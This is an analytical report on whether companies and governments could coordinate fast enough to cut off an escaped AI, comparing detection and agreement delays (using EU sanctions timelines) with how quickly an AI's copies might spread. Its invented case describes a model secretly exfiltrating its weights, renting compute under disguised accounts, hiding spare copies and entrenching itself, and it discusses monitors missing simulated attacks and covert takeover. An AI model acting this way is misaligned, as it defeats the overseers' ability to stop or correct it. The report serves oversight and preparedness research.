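# How long joint action takes, compared with how fast an AI could move beyond its reach

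## The period in which an AI depends on people, and what cutting it off would require

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots and software agents is stored as a large file of numbers, called its weights. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable processors, which need electricity, cooling and usually a network connection for as long as the model runs. People build and repair all this equipment, and companies and governments control it. If a model began to act against the wishes of its developer and everyone else, these companies and governments could in principle stop it by withdrawing its compute (the processing hardware, or access to it), its power, its network access or other services it runs on. This report calls such a withdrawal a cut-off.

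One supplier acting alone may need only minutes to cut off an AI. Several companies and governments acting together need longer, since they have to notice the trouble, find its cause, agree on a measure and carry it out, and the AI can use that time to move out of their reach. So the chance to stop it might pass even if all of them were willing to help. How likely that is depends on how long they take to act compared with how long the AI needs to get out of reach.

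### What a running AI needs, and who supplies it

According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), large AI systems run in data centres that each draw tens to hundreds of megawatts and also need cooling, water, optical links and a grid connection. One copy of a model occupies only a small part of such a site, but it can't run unless the site is working. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) counts the specialised technicians who maintain the equipment as part of the infrastructure, along with the chips and the telecommunications networks.

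A data centre depends on a long supply chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the points where that chain relies on only a few firms: ASML of the Netherlands for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan for making advanced chips, a few Korean and American firms for fast memory, and NVIDIA for the leading AI processors. Governments can restrict exports of processors, equipment and cloud services, but restrictions on new chips work slowly. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a graphics processor, the usual AI chip, lasts about five to seven years, so an AI that could get no new chips might keep running on its old ones for years. A cut-off that has to work within days depends on the suppliers whose withdrawal takes effect at once: the cloud company that rents out the processors, the network operator and the power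 company.

A few companies own most of the processors, but more than one would have to be contacted. Epoch AI, which collects data on the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's total. Most AI hardware therefore runs jobs for other customers, and a model running where it should not would be one more job among them.

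A cut-off can be quick when a single company holds every copy of a model and cooperates. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to a headline that Perez cites. AI agents that work through many services are harder to stop. Perez points out that the developer, the business that deploys the agent and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only a part of the system, and that a halt in one place may leave it running in another.

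Cutting off an AI could also harm people who rely on the same infrastructure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five "survival dependencies" of an AI (data centres, networks, robots, production and power), roughly in order of the collateral damage that shutting each one down would do. Closing a data centre hurts its customers, while shutting down power and production could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. People are likely to hesitate longer before ordering a cut-off that has to go further down the list.

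### How long the dependence might last

The dependence period is the time during which AI systems cannot maintain and expand their physical base without human labour. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population as the milestone for its end. She means a set of AI systems, along with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them, that could keep multiplying indefinitely if all humans died at once.

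To stay switched on, a self-sufficient population of AIs would have to repair and eventually replace its power supply, buildings and chips. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. The population would not count as self-sufficient if people still ran its power plants, even if robots could run them. Cotra accepts this requirement because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

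The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this forecast is far too early. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) sets out his disagreement with Cotra. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%, gave 50 years as his median, and allowed a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes. His reasons come largely from watching robots. Six years earlier he had written about a company whose delivery robots worked well on pavements and seemed about to be everywhere, but they still are not. He argued that humanoid robots lack anything like a human hand and break down too often. Even after someone builds a fully satisfactory prototype, he expected it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines. He added that much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory going is unwritten. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and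 left the machines and textbooks behind, he thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

Cotra answered that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and that the software is improving fast. She argued that chip-making is profitable enough that companies will train AIs on the unwritten parts of it, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also did not rule out a route that needs few robots, in which very capable systems direct laboratory research towards tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doubted that such a technology would come quickly. They disagree mainly about how fast the physical world can change once the software is good enough, and neither has much evidence beyond analogies.

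They were closer to agreement on weaker milestones. Cotra asked about an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could keep going by wearing cameras and earpieces and doing what the AI told them. Lee agreed that people following directions could sustain an AI-run society a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. But he thought a thousand was too few. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and such jobs add up. He had in mind tens of millions of people, which is also Cotra's guess for how many the present AI population needs. She would like somebody to measure the number and track it as it falls, because if it reached a thousand or a few hundred, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she turned the single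 milestone into a scale, from "adequacy", the point at which machines could just barely keep producing AI without any people, to "supremacy", the point at which removing the people would raise output.

The gap between the two forecasts matters less when they are compared with sanctions or emergency orders, because even five years, the early end of Cotra's range, is more than 1,800 days. An AI's dependence on people could also weaken if a capable AI needed much less hardware, since it would then be less tied to large data centres, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes.

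### Why the dependence gives some people hope

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. In a hopeful reply, AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would soon fail as well, because the grid would go down, parts would break, and nobody would make new ones. An AI with long-term goals therefore has a reason to keep people alive and working until it can replace them.

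AI Impacts argues that an AI would have to practise before replacing the workers it depends on, because it would be reckless to stake its survival on an untested ability to rebuild one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. It adds that people would find it far easier to spot an AI practising semiconductor manufacture than one lying about its aims. Lee made a similar argument in the discussion under an earlier article in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He said that anyone building factories for a robot army would need permits, recruits and deliveries, and that somebody would report the work to a government that could shut it down. AI Impacts also thinks an AI would find it hard to persuade or enslave the workers, because there are so many of them in so many places.

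That last reply seems too quick, because most of the workers need not know whom they are serving and so need no persuading. A technician who repairs a cooling pump keeps every program in the building running, including any that should not be there. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and stay in control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. One reader of the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but complained that the interesting question was how long.

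### Why a long dependence period can go with a short cut-off window

The hopeful case is about how AIs in general depend on people in general. Cutting off one AI requires particular people to withdraw particular things, and the cut-off window is the time during which they could still stop that AI by doing so. Suppose a model has spread to a few hundred rented or stolen machines around the world. It needs the power grid as much as it did before, so the dependence period is no shorter. But nobody can now list the suppliers whose withdrawal would stop it, unless the list includes the companies that supply everyone's electricity.

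Gruetzemacher describes a similar period, the "self-exfiltration window", in which a highly capable system has recently begun to operate independently but still relies on identifiable compute and networks because it has not yet set up reserves elsewhere. He calls this phase narrow but gives no figure. He also thinks an incident that spreads beyond one data centre is unlikely to stay within two or three.

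Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) reach a similar view in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, looking at the problem from the side of the authorities, who must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it off. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but report that chips that reliably report their own location do not yet exist, even as working prototypes. Most of the halt plans they review depend on keeping model weights from spreading, because their spread could make control impossible.

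People can also lose the chance to cut off an AI while knowing exactly where it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organizations that keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but find that doing so would be too damaging because finance, logistics or medicine has come to rely on it and no substitute is ready. Hidden copies and dependence on an AI's services are both forms of entrenchment, which makes removing the AI impossible or too damaging.

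### The two clocks

The time people take to respond and the time an AI takes to move beyond their reach are both counted from the AI's first unauthorized act. People first go through the detection lag, which ends when someone notices the act, and then the coordination delay, which ends when a joint measure takes effect. The coordination delay consists of attribution, agreement and execution. The AI has to copy its weights, obtain compute and entrench itself. These stages can overlap, and none of them needs anyone's approval.

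Take an invented case, with invented dates. A developer in the United States has a capable model at work on its own servers. On day 0 the model, without permission, sends a copy of its weights to storage outside the company. So far this is only a file. By day 3 the model has obtained compute, and copies of it are running at four cloud companies, two in the United States, one in Germany and one in Japan, under accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. (How fast real models can do such things is a matter for tests.)

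On day 10 an engineer at the German company notices that one account is behaving oddly. Detection took ten days and could easily have taken longer, since nobody has the job of watching all four companies at once. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes AI oversight as spread across partly overlapping instruments and fragmented between jurisdictions.

The engineer closes the account, which stops one of the four copies, but she still does not know what was running, whether a human thief was behind it, or where else to look. Attribution, which means establishing who or what is responsible with enough confidence to act, takes until day 14, because the German company has to recognize that the program is an AI model, the developer has to confirm that the model is its own, and the other cloud companies have to search their customers' accounts. Perez describes a similar delay in July 2026, when OpenAI's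 agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Next, the developer seeks agreement to shut down the three remaining copies at the same moment. The two American companies are ready to do it on request, but the Japanese company wants an order from its own government, whose officials want to see the evidence. Nobody refuses, but answering their reasonable questions takes until day 20. Unclear authority is a common obstacle even in much smaller matters. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 for analysis, and found that in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical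 for physical harms and for agents. Many of those incidents were deepfakes, frauds or biased risk scores, so the 80% figure does not predict what would happen in a case like this one.

Meanwhile, the model has begun to entrench itself. It sells a bookkeeping service through one of the American accounts to several hundred small firms, some of which will protest loudly when the service disappears. It has also stored spare copies of its weights on idle machines where nothing looks unusual.

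The decision is made on day 20 and takes effect on day 22, an execution lag of two days. In that time, staff have to find every machine behind the accounts, keep evidence, and deal with the scheduled tasks and already-sent instructions that, as Perez notes, a halted agent leaves behind. The coordination delay, from day 10 to day 22, is twelve days. The cut-off works if the model is still running only at the three companies and staff have found the spare copies. But if the model rented processors from a fifth company on day 17, after the search of the accounts had ended, the order reaches three copies and misses the one that can restart the others.

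## The argument that delay alone could waste the chance, and the arithmetic behind it

In the invented case, nobody refused to help, and the order still missed a copy of the model. The general argument behind the case has three premises:

1. A cut-off works only until the AI has copies, compute or supporters beyond the reach of the parties that carry it out.
2. It takes several parties to carry it out.
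3. Together, those parties need longer than the AI needs to get beyond their reach.

It follows that the cut-off window can close even though every party was willing.

Parts of this argument appear in other writing on AI risk. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects rapid AI progress to bring problems that people must settle much faster than their institutions normally work. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2025, warns that unless somebody prepares a way to shut AIs down, confusion within organizations, disputes over jurisdiction and lawsuits will delay any response. The third premise requires that the delay last longer than the window, which neither text shows.

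### What "alone" demands

A cut-off can also fail because nobody notices the AI in time, or because somebody refuses to help. To keep these causes apart, let L be the detection lag, C the coordination delay, and W the time from the AI's first unauthorized act until the window closes. Slow coordination costs the parties their chance only if

L < W < L + C.

If W is smaller than L, the AI is out of reach before anyone notices it, and faster agreement would not help. If W is larger than L + C, the cut-off comes in time. In the invented case, L was 10 days, C was 12 and W was 17, so the order came five days too late.

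To blame delay alone, one must also show that C is the shortest time in which willing parties could have finished, and recorded delays are usually longer than that. Suppose a council of ministers took 60 days to agree on one embargo, 20 days on another, and 3 days on a third. The third case proves that the council's rules allow a decision in three days. The other two probably took longer mainly because somebody wanted better evidence, held out for a concession, or was in no hurry. Comparing an AI's speed with the 60-day figure would therefore reveal little about whether willing parties could have acted in time.

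The fastest case can also understate how long joint action takes. Officials may have drafted the three-day embargo months before, in which case they would need longer to respond to a threat nobody had foreseen. Preparation shortens the minimum response time, which is why MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls for protocols, plans and a chain of command before anyone needs them.

In the invented case, reaching agreement took six of the twelve days. If the Japanese officials had accepted the evidence at once, the order would have taken effect on day 16, one day before the model reached the fifth company. So delay alone lost the chance only if their procedure required more than one of those six days.

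### Beyond whose reach?

Whether the first premise holds depends on how much damage the parties will accept, because more damaging measures can reach further. If an order to three cloud companies missed a hidden copy of the AI, cutting power to the whole country would still stop it. Gruetzemacher separates losses of control that would be extremely costly to reverse from those that would be impossible to reverse, and an AI that has escaped a narrow order may still be in the first group. The parties therefore lose the chance to use less damaging measures first, and the chance to use ruinous ones much later, if at all. The premise holds once one specifies the measure.

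People's dependence on an AI is a poor example of how delay alone could waste the chance to unplug it. A reader commenting on *Un-unpluggability*, a post about whether people could just unplug an AI, predicted that dependence will make unplugging the systems unthinkable, even if everyone agreed that they had a 1% chance of contributing to human extinction. But such dependence probably builds up over years, and it would prevent a cut-off by making people unwilling to act.

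### How fast the AI's side might move

The best-known estimates of speed concern how fast an AI's abilities could grow, rather than how fast its copies could multiply. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" to mean the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which is far above it. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He wrote that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so that only preparations already in place would matter.

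Bostrom treated the rate of improvement as the effort put into making a system smarter, divided by the difficulty of doing so. He expected the effort to grow after AI reached human level, first because the field would attract much more money and talent, and then because the AI would do most of the work of improving itself. He expected the difficulty to stay level or fall. He therefore thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

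*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lays out these steps but finds them too weak. It argues that many projects attract more effort without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world, and that the easy gains, such as buying more hardware or reading the whole internet, would probably be used up before AI reached human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a takeoff within hours or days absurd because science and engineering do not work that fast.

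Takeoff speed and the cut-off window differ. An AI no smarter than a competent programmer might spread out of reach, while a superintelligence might still be confined to one building where people could switch it off. But Bostrom's classes help to show when the argument from delay applies. If an AI could move out of reach within minutes, no two governments could agree in time, and hardly any single company could act. If it would take decades, a few weeks of negotiation won't matter much. Delay alone is most likely to be decisive when the AI needs days or weeks, and much of that range falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate classes.

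Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Kraus (2025) reviews their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*: such a system could in principle think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself within minutes and use strategies that nobody has thought of. In their story, an AI named Sable secretly steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy and starts a pandemic, and nobody ever suspects an AI. The Spectator reports that the book allows that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. That would leave a window for action, but people might not know about it. MIRI likewise expects a superintelligence to make itself either indispensable or undetectable until it can strike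 decisively.

Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need the second premise. Even a single government that controlled every data centre in the world would lose to Sable if it noticed nothing, so they want an international treaty that stops the research beforehand, not just quicker coordination afterwards. Kraus doubts that Sable's developers would do almost no safety testing, that the world would have no meaningful AI regulation, and that intelligence agencies would blame human hackers every time they detected the AI's cyberattacks. He also sees no proof that AI will jump from too weak to be dangerous to too strong to stop. In a related comment on *The problem*, a reader on the forum LessWrong estimated that three years with near-human AIs before any obvious superintelligence would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

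### How much an AI could grow during a delay

If the number of running copies doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a delay of T days. Over the invented case's twelve-day coordination delay, the number grows 8-fold if it doubles every four days, 64-fold if every two days, and 4,096-fold if daily. Because the delay is in the exponent, halving it reduces the growth factor to its square root, so six days of daily doubling produce 64-fold growth. Twenty doublings turn one copy into about a million. MIRI makes the same point about self-replicating machines and organisms, saying that people tend to underestimate how few doublings it takes for them to go from undetectable to everywhere.

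The formula fails once the hardware runs out. An AI that can get only enough processors to run a thousand copies of itself stops growing after about ten doublings, however long the parties take to act.

The doubling time may not stay constant either, and even a constant one doesn't show how long each step takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes it from the generation time, which is how long one round of a feedback loop takes. A process that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two. Suppose an AI needs a week to gain access to a large cluster and then starts 128 copies at once. Its doubling time is one day, and the formula gives 64 copies on day six, but anyone who cuts it off that day finds only the original. If an AI instead gets better at obtaining compute as it spreads, its doubling time shrinks and the formula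 gives too low a number. How short the doubling time might be in practice has to be measured in experiments such as Palisade Research's.

### Why a partial cut-off can help

The simple formula also leaves out losses. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a growth equation from biology in which AI systems add new members to their population while others run out of funds, lose access or get shut down. In the simplest version, each member tries to add members on its own. An attempt lasts a time τ and succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ new members on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members during each period τ. The population then grows at the rate (κq − μ)/τ. If κq is smaller than μ, it shrinks.

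Some invented figures show what a partial cut-off could achieve. Suppose each attempt takes a day and has a one-in-four chance of adding two copies, so that κq is 0.5. If the population loses 15% of its copies a day, it doubles about every two days and grows 67-fold in twelve days. If a few cloud companies start closing accounts without waiting for the rest, and losses rise to 35% a day, the doubling time lengthens to 4.6 days and the population grows only 6-fold over the same period. At losses of 60% a day it shrinks, and fewer than a third of the copies are left after twelve days. So the parties that are ready first can give the others more time to act, and they might even eliminate the population without them.

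This is a good objection to the third premise, but partial measures can also come too late. Crawley and Tanaka also consider AIs that work together and are more likely to succeed as their number grows. Such a population declines if it is below a critical size and grows rapidly if it is above it, even though no single member has become more capable. Higher losses raise that critical size, so the same partial cut-off might wipe out a population of 50 but only slow down a population of 500. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and do not offer it as a forecast. It assumes that compute never becomes scarce and that large populations lose the same fraction of members as small ones, although a large population may well be easier to notice.

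### How long it takes to wait for everyone

The time people need also follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that n parties start deliberating at the same moment and decide independently, and that each takes an exponentially distributed time with mean m. This means that a party is equally likely to decide in any given hour, however long it has already been thinking. Most parties decide fairly quickly and a few take very long. While k parties are still undecided, the average wait for the next decision is m/k. Adding up the waits, from n undecided parties down to one, gives the average time until all have agreed:

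m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

The EU has 27 member states, each of which can veto sanctions. If each needed two days on average to decide, the first would be ready in under two hours and the first 15 in about 1.6 days, but all 27 would need about 7.8 days. Waiting for the last state after the other 26 had decided would account for two of those days. One time in ten, the wait for all 27 would last longer than eleven days. Having to wait for the slowest members matters much more than the size of the group, since doubling it to 54 would add only about 1.4 days.

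These results depend heavily on the assumption that the governments decide independently. If all 27 are waiting for the same laboratory report and decide as soon as it arrives, they are ready together, after two days on average. If instead each one starts only when the one before it has finished, the average is 27 times two days, or 54 days. A single government that needs 20 days on average to recall its parliament also makes the whole group take at least that long on average. Real decisions also have a minimum length, which the exponential distribution lacks. If every government first needs a day to translate and read the file, that adds a day to both the 1.6 and the 7.8 days.

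The table combines the two formulas to show how many times over an AI's copies would multiply during each average delay, counted from when the parties begin to deliberate.

| How the 27 parties decide | Average delay | Copies double every 12 hours | Copies double every day | Copies double every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, first 15 suffice | 1.6 days | 9 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Independently, all must agree | 7.8 days | nearly 50,000 | 220 | 2.2 |
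| One after another, all must agree | 54 days | hardware runs out | hardware runs out | 210 |

The unanimity rule does little harm if the AI's copies double every week and the parties deliberate at the same time, but it could decide the outcome if copies double every day or faster. The average growth is also larger than the growth over an average delay, because an unusually long delay adds more copies than an unusually short one prevents. If copies double every two days, they multiply 15-fold over the average delay of 7.8 days, but the average growth over all the possible delays of the 27 parties is about 29-fold.

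These sums all assume that the AI keeps running until people agree to stop it, but it could instead be set to stop unless they agree to keep it running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence. If the licence lapsed unless every party renewed it, a delay by any one of them would stop the AI. But countries would first have to get such a mechanism into all advanced chips, and the think tank says existing versions need hardening.

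### Parties that agree and still wait

Parties can delay a measure even when they all want it. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, asked why countries let ruinous budget deficits and inflation continue when everyone could see that they had to end. In many of the episodes they studied, the groups involved agreed that taxes had to rise or spending had to fall, but they disagreed about who should pay, and each tried to outwait the others.

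Economists call this a war of attrition. In the model, the group that gives in pays more than half of the new taxes. Waiting hurts every group, but each knows only how much waiting hurts it. A group therefore holds out as long as the expected gain from waiting another moment exceeds the harm from waiting. That expected gain is the chance that its rival gives in at that moment, multiplied by what the group would then save. As its rival holds out, the group learns that the rival is tougher than it had hoped, and eventually one side gives in. The more unequally the taxes are split, the longer this takes on average.

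A cut-off could stall in the same way. Three cloud companies may agree that an AI must be shut down, while each hopes that another will close the largest site, compensate the customers and face the lawsuits. The argument about delay alone assumes that the parties are not only willing to see the AI stopped but also ready to bear their shares of the burden at once. Historical delays caused by bargaining therefore don't support it, however long they were.

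A rough sign that the parties' rules didn't require a delay is that they finally accept terms that were available all along. Alesina and Drazen observed that successful stabilization programmes often looked much like earlier ones that had failed. Raymond Poincaré's French programme of 1926 closely resembled his programme of 1924, and Israel's programme of July 1985 contained many measures that its government had rejected before. The parties may still have learned something during the delay, if only that nobody else was going to give way. Alesina and Drazen also found that partial measures could either speed up or delay the full settlement, so a partial cut-off that makes an AI look contained could reduce the pressure on the remaining parties to act.

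### Could one party act, or a machine?

The second premise is false when every copy of an AI runs at one company. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of incident includes cases that the developer can easily end without outside help. Once copies run on other companies' machines, there is no longer what Axios calls a "single plug to pull". The objection therefore holds for the beginning of an incident, when the least effort is needed.

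A single government might also act first, without consulting others. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a blog post about deterrence between states, argues that a country about to face a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, even war, because waiting could be too late. Acting alone could save months of diplomacy. But preventive action needs a target, such as a rival's known data centre, and copies of an AI scattered across ordinary rented machines don't provide one. Gruetzemacher notes that a government trying to reach copies abroad would have to violate other countries' sovereignty. If those countries resisted, the government could lose the cooperation it needed to deal with the remaining copies.

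Defenders can use fast AI too. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to continuously check what more capable systems write and remember. He also thinks billions of competent AI agents may exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some of them could help resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might collude with one another. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think, and that it need not be perfect to prevent large-scale collusion.

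Companies have begun to take people out of the fastest steps. OpenAI told Axios that it aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. For now, when its monitoring raises an alarm, responders must pause the activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit-breakers", modelled on halts in stock trading and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors, for incidents in which AI systems get out of control without any of them working against people. He wants them at single sites, nationally and across borders.

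Software of this kind can shorten detection, attribution and execution. It saves less time on agreement, because a procedure that requires a minister's signature still has to wait for the minister, unless the government has delegated the decision in advance. At present, a single company can apply most of the automatic measures to its own systems, so they save the most time in cases that don't require several parties to act.

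### Acting early or waiting for better evidence

Automatic shutdown will sometimes do needless damage, because some alarms are false. Suppose the parties think there is a 30% chance that an AI has really escaped. A needless cut-off would do 10 units of damage, missing a real escape would do 1,000, and for simplicity a justified cut-off does none. The expected damage from acting now is 0.7 × 10, or 7 units. Waiting a day would settle whether the AI has escaped, but there is some chance h that by then it will be too late to stop it, so the expected damage from waiting is 0.3 × h × 1,000, or 300h. Waiting is better only if h is below about 2.3%. If the parties have only a few days in which to stop the AI, h will usually be higher, and they should act on the weak evidence they have.

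The answer changes if only a broad measure would work. Suppose a needless cut-off would do 500 units of harm, because it would take down networks and power that people depend on. Acting now then has an expected harm of 350, while waiting has an expected harm of at most 300, even if the window is certain to close. The parties would be right to wait, even though they might lose their chance. Gruetzemacher reaches a similar position without the arithmetic. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much harm. He wants extremely confident verification first, but admits that it may not come quickly.

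A willing government may still ask for another day of evidence before it shuts down a power grid, and no reform of its procedures would remove that day. The delay therefore belongs in the minimum time that joint action takes. Afterwards, it is hard to tell whether a government that asked for more evidence was willing to act, since a reluctant one can ask for it too.

### If the AI stays hidden

Everything so far depends on somebody noticing the AI while the window is still open. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarizes a takeover scenario of Bostrom's in which the AI prepares covertly before it acts openly. While preparing, it pretends to be harmless and, if it needs to, escapes from human control. If its preparations are good enough, W is smaller than L and the speed of governments makes no difference.

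Monitoring is not yet reliable enough to dismiss this concern. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results are not an estimate of how often a real escape would go unnoticed.

Detection may well be the tighter constraint, but coordination still matters whenever detection comes in time, because the parties then have only W − L days to finish. In the invented case, they had seven days for a job that took twelve. The cut-off would have succeeded if someone had noticed the odd account six days sooner or if the parties had agreed six days faster, because either change would have put the order into effect on day 16.

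## How long joint sanctions have taken

Sanctions are among the best-documented cases of many governments agreeing to withdraw something others depend on, such as trade, banking or the right to travel. The EU's sanctions are especially useful to compare with a cut-off, because 27 governments must agree on them and the dates are public. The fastest took effect within two days of the event that prompted them, while the slowest, an embargo on Russian oil, took more than nine months. Most of the difference came from preparation, cost and bargaining rather than the procedure itself.

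### From a proposal to a measure in force

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, describes the procedure in *The adoption of EU sanctions*. A member state or the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, proposes a measure. If it affects trade or finance, the High Representative and the European Commission, the EU's executive, also draft a regulation setting out what companies and banks may no longer do. The EU has grouped many such measures against Russia into numbered packages.

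National officials then negotiate the text. Giumelli, Hoffmann and Książczakova (2021), in *The when, what, where and why of European Union sanctions*, name the main committees: the Working Party of Foreign Relations Counsellors, the Political and Security Committee, and Coreper, where the member states' ambassadors meet. Finally, the Council of the EU, with one minister from each country, must approve the measure unanimously, so a single government can block it. The Council adopts its decision and the regulation at the same time, so the second legal text adds no delay. Member states enforce the sanctions, and for arms embargoes and travel bans they also need national legislation.

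Once the last government stops objecting, EU sanctions can take effect within about a day. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts 19th sanctions package*, Slovakia lifted its reservations about that package on the evening of 22 October 2025, and the member states approved it the next day by written procedure, without a meeting. One of the package's legal acts, a Council of the EU (2025) decision that added names to a blacklist, came into force the day the package was approved.

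Many measures also include a wind-down period, in which companies may finish existing contracts. Crowell & Moring's *Deadlock Broken* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the wind-down periods in the 20th package. The texts entered into force on 24 April 2026, but a ban on dealing with 20 more Russian banks began on 14 May. Companies could carry out certain export contracts until 25 July, and a ban on terminal services for Russian liquefied natural gas starts on 1 January 2027.

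The United Nations Security Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Council's sanctions bind every country in the UN, and the EU automatically puts them into its own law. This can be faster than the EU's procedure when the five agree, but each of the five can block sanctions against itself. On 25 February 2022, the day after invading Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the invasion.

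### The dates

The brackets in the table show the number of days since the trigger. The table's three most recent packages had no single trigger apart from the continuing war, so their count starts at the proposal.

| Measure | Trigger | Proposal | Adoption | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN embargo on Iraq, Resolution 661 | Invasion of Kuwait, 2 Aug 1990 | Drafted after the invasion | 6 Aug (4) | Binding at once; Council authorizes naval enforcement 25 Aug (23) |
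| EU measures on Russian finance, arms and oil technology | Downing of flight MH17, 17 July 2014 | Ministers ask for drafts 22 July (5) | 31 July (14) | 1 Aug (15) |
| EU blacklist for Belarus | Disputed election, 9 Aug 2020 | Ministers back new listings 14 Aug (5) | 2 Oct (54) | 2 Oct (54) |
| EU first package | Russia recognizes breakaway regions of Ukraine, 21 Feb 2022 | 22 Feb (1) | 23 Feb (2) | 23 Feb (2) |
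| EU second package | Invasion of Ukraine, 24 Feb 2022 | Leaders agree 24 Feb (0) | 25 Feb (1) | 26 Feb (2) |
| Removal of seven Russian banks from SWIFT | Same invasion | Announced 26 Feb (2) | 2 March (6) | 12 March (16) |
| EU oil embargo | Same invasion | 4 May (69) | 3 June (99) | Seaborne crude 5 Dec 2022 (284); refined products 5 Feb 2023 (346) |
| EU 19th package | Continuing war | 19 Sept 2025 | 23 Oct 2025 (34) | Blacklist same day; full LNG ban 1 Jan 2027 |
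| EU 20th package | Continuing war | 6 Feb 2026 | 23 April 2026 (76) | From 24 April 2026 to Jan 2027 |
| EU 21st package | Continuing war | 9 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 (44) | Mostly on publication; one refinery ban six months later |

SWIFT is the messaging network through which banks send each other payment instructions, so a bank without it finds international business slow and difficult.

The Commission presented its 22nd package on 23 November 2026, but it is still only a proposal. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brussels unveils 22nd Russia sanctions package draft* (2026) reports that it would remove about 60 more banks from SWIFT. On 12 October, the EU had blacklisted about 1,600 people and organizations, its largest single addition since the full-scale war began. Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) calls those listings the 22nd package, but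 the Commission gave that number to its November proposal.

### Why some measures came quickly

The EU could adopt its February 2022 sanctions packages quickly, even though any of its 27 governments could have blocked them, because most of the work was already done. By comparison, a few companies and one ministry took six days to agree in the invented case of the escaped AI. Szép (2022), in *Unmatched Levels of Sanctions Coordination*, writes that the US, the EU and their allies had been threatening Russia with economic consequences since late 2021 and used the weeks before the invasion to prepare them. If the count starts with those threats, the first package took at least seven weeks. Portela (2022), in *Sanctions, Conflict and Democratic Backsliding*, adds that the Group of Seven, a club of large rich democracies, had agreed on the measures before the Council adopted them.

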